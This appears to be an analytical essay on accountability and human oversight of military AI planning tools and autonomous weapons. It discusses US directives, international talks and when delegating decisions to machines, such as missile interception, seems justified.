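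American policy holds the chain of command responsible if a machine's plan goes wrong. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) keeps commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting Americans' civil liberties when they use AI. CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the memorandum more broadly, as placing accountability for AI within the military chain of command instead of with outside regulators.

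Philosophers worry about a "responsibility gap", in which so many people and machines contribute to an outcome that blaming any one of them seems unfair. Suppose a plan cuts the only road to a hospital. A contractor wrote the reward function, a sergeant loaded an old map, the software dropped the better option, and the major who approved the plan had four minutes to review it. The commander must answer for the result, but she may have had no way of knowing that the plan would cut the road.

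The gap seems narrower for a recommended plan than for a weapon already launched, because someone could question the plan before the order went out. If the tool gave them no way to do so, the serious mistake was putting it into service, and whoever accepted it without adequate testing should share the blame. Identifying that person requires records of the software version, the data, the options shown and discarded, and the time each reviewer took. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* recommends that units appoint responsible-AI officers to document system flaws and user mistakes, much as the services already report safety mishaps.

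Lawful plans can also cause problems when software produces them in large numbers. Combatants may attack enemy forces but don't have to attack every lawful target, and limited capacity has always restrained them. Shereshevsky compares a human process that finds 100 legitimate targets a year with a system that produces 50 a day, or over 18,000 a year. An officer could correctly approve every one. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany suggest presuming that software-assisted strikes are illegal above a fixed level of civilian harm, or allowing them only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky concedes that a defender might respond by hiding more of its forces among civilians. Nobody knows whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software.

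### Rules written for weapons

The main American policy on autonomy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". As of March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 edition as the latest. In June the White House ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in July, so the 2023 text may no longer be in force.

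The 2023 edition of the directive largely omits decision support. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or gives commanders ranked courses of action. The directive applies to a missile that selects its own target, but not to software whose recommendation leads a colonel to fire 40 ordinary missiles. They attribute this gap to a mistaken assumption that such systems preserve human control.

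CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close this gap by treating the whole chain of software, from detection to strike, as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring targeting tools under the rules, but it might not cover a tool that only suggests which bridge a brigade should cross. If the definition were loose, it could also subject harmless logistics software to burdensome weapons reviews. Just Security calls for tighter definitions within the existing structure, because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous weapons, supervised systems and "agentic warfare". A separate, shorter rule for decision support, with tests of the reviewers as well as the software, looks more workable than broadening the definition of "weapon".

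The US Department of War's January 2026 AI strategy included a project to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support. In June, the department's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, promised a network of agents that would keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision", according to NDTV.

International talks have produced even less on this point. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this did not cover conventional planning. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released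 after the talks includes this agreement. China's account, described in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), referred more generally to keeping AI "always under human control".

Even a written promise of human involvement would leave largely open how closely, and when, a person must be involved. Involvement includes a commander studying a plan for an hour, an operator approving a target in 20 seconds and, arguably, an official having set the limits a month ago.

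The Science Diplomat reports in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on November 21 to start developing rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will bind them. The text may not cover planning tools, which do not fire weapons. However, Kahn and colleagues note that a provisional text from the UN expert group in May 2025 called for measures to detect, correct or mitigate automation bias. If the final text keeps this language, it would apply to people supervising weapons, and an army could extend any resulting training to its planning staffs.

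### When to delegate

The best argument for letting machines act without approval is missile defence. A missile travelling at 900 metres a second reaches a ship 20 kilometres away in 22 seconds. If eight arrive together and an officer needs ten seconds to approve each interception, approving them all takes 80 seconds, by which time the missiles have sunk the ship. The task is also narrow, engineers can test it thoroughly, and choosing to wait has a known and terrible result.

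Past air-defence accidents show that neither people nor machines should automatically be given priority. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people in all. Horowitz and Kahn say an established habit of defaulting to the automatic settings made the accidents more likely. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The sensible response is for people to prepare beforehand by marking civilian air routes, deciding when to switch on the automatic mode, and training crews to recognise both kinds of failure.

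Lost communications are a second good case for letting machines act without approval for each move. If jamming cuts off a group of uncrewed vehicles, requiring approval for every move would leave them stationary and exposed. They could reasonably keep moving, hide or return fire within limits. But the longer they are cut off, the more likely it is that an earlier approval is out of date, and news of a ceasefire could not reach them. Permission to attack should therefore expire after a set time, though permission to withdraw need not.

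The case for delegating less to machines is strongest when there is time to think. A headquarters planning a month of strikes gains little by approving the plan in one minute instead of one day, and the consequences most likely to matter are those missing from the simulator.

| Level of command | Typical decision | Time to decide | Arrangement that seems to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship or air-defence battery | Intercepting missiles | Seconds | Limits set beforehand, with a person able to switch the system off |
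| Company or battalion | Moving uncrewed vehicles | Minutes | A person approves the plan, watches it, and separately approves attacks on people |
| Brigade or division | Choosing a course of action | Hours | The staff sketches its own plan first, then uses the tool to challenge it |
| Campaign headquarters | Setting priorities for strikes | Days or weeks | As for a brigade, with outside review of the assumptions |
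| Government | Whether to escalate, negotiate or stop | Hours to months | People decide, and software at most suggests questions |

Oversight is difficult when a junior commander has seconds to make a decision that belongs to a government. A captain facing another navy's ships in a crisis may have 22 seconds to react to what looks like a missile launch, while the two governments need hours to talk. Intercepting the missile is easy to delegate, because a mistaken interception over empty sea usually wastes only an interceptor. Firing back at the ship that seems to have launched it could start a war. A government can automate the interception and keep the decision to return fire for itself, but it has to make that choice before the ships sail and accept that it may lose a ship while it decides.
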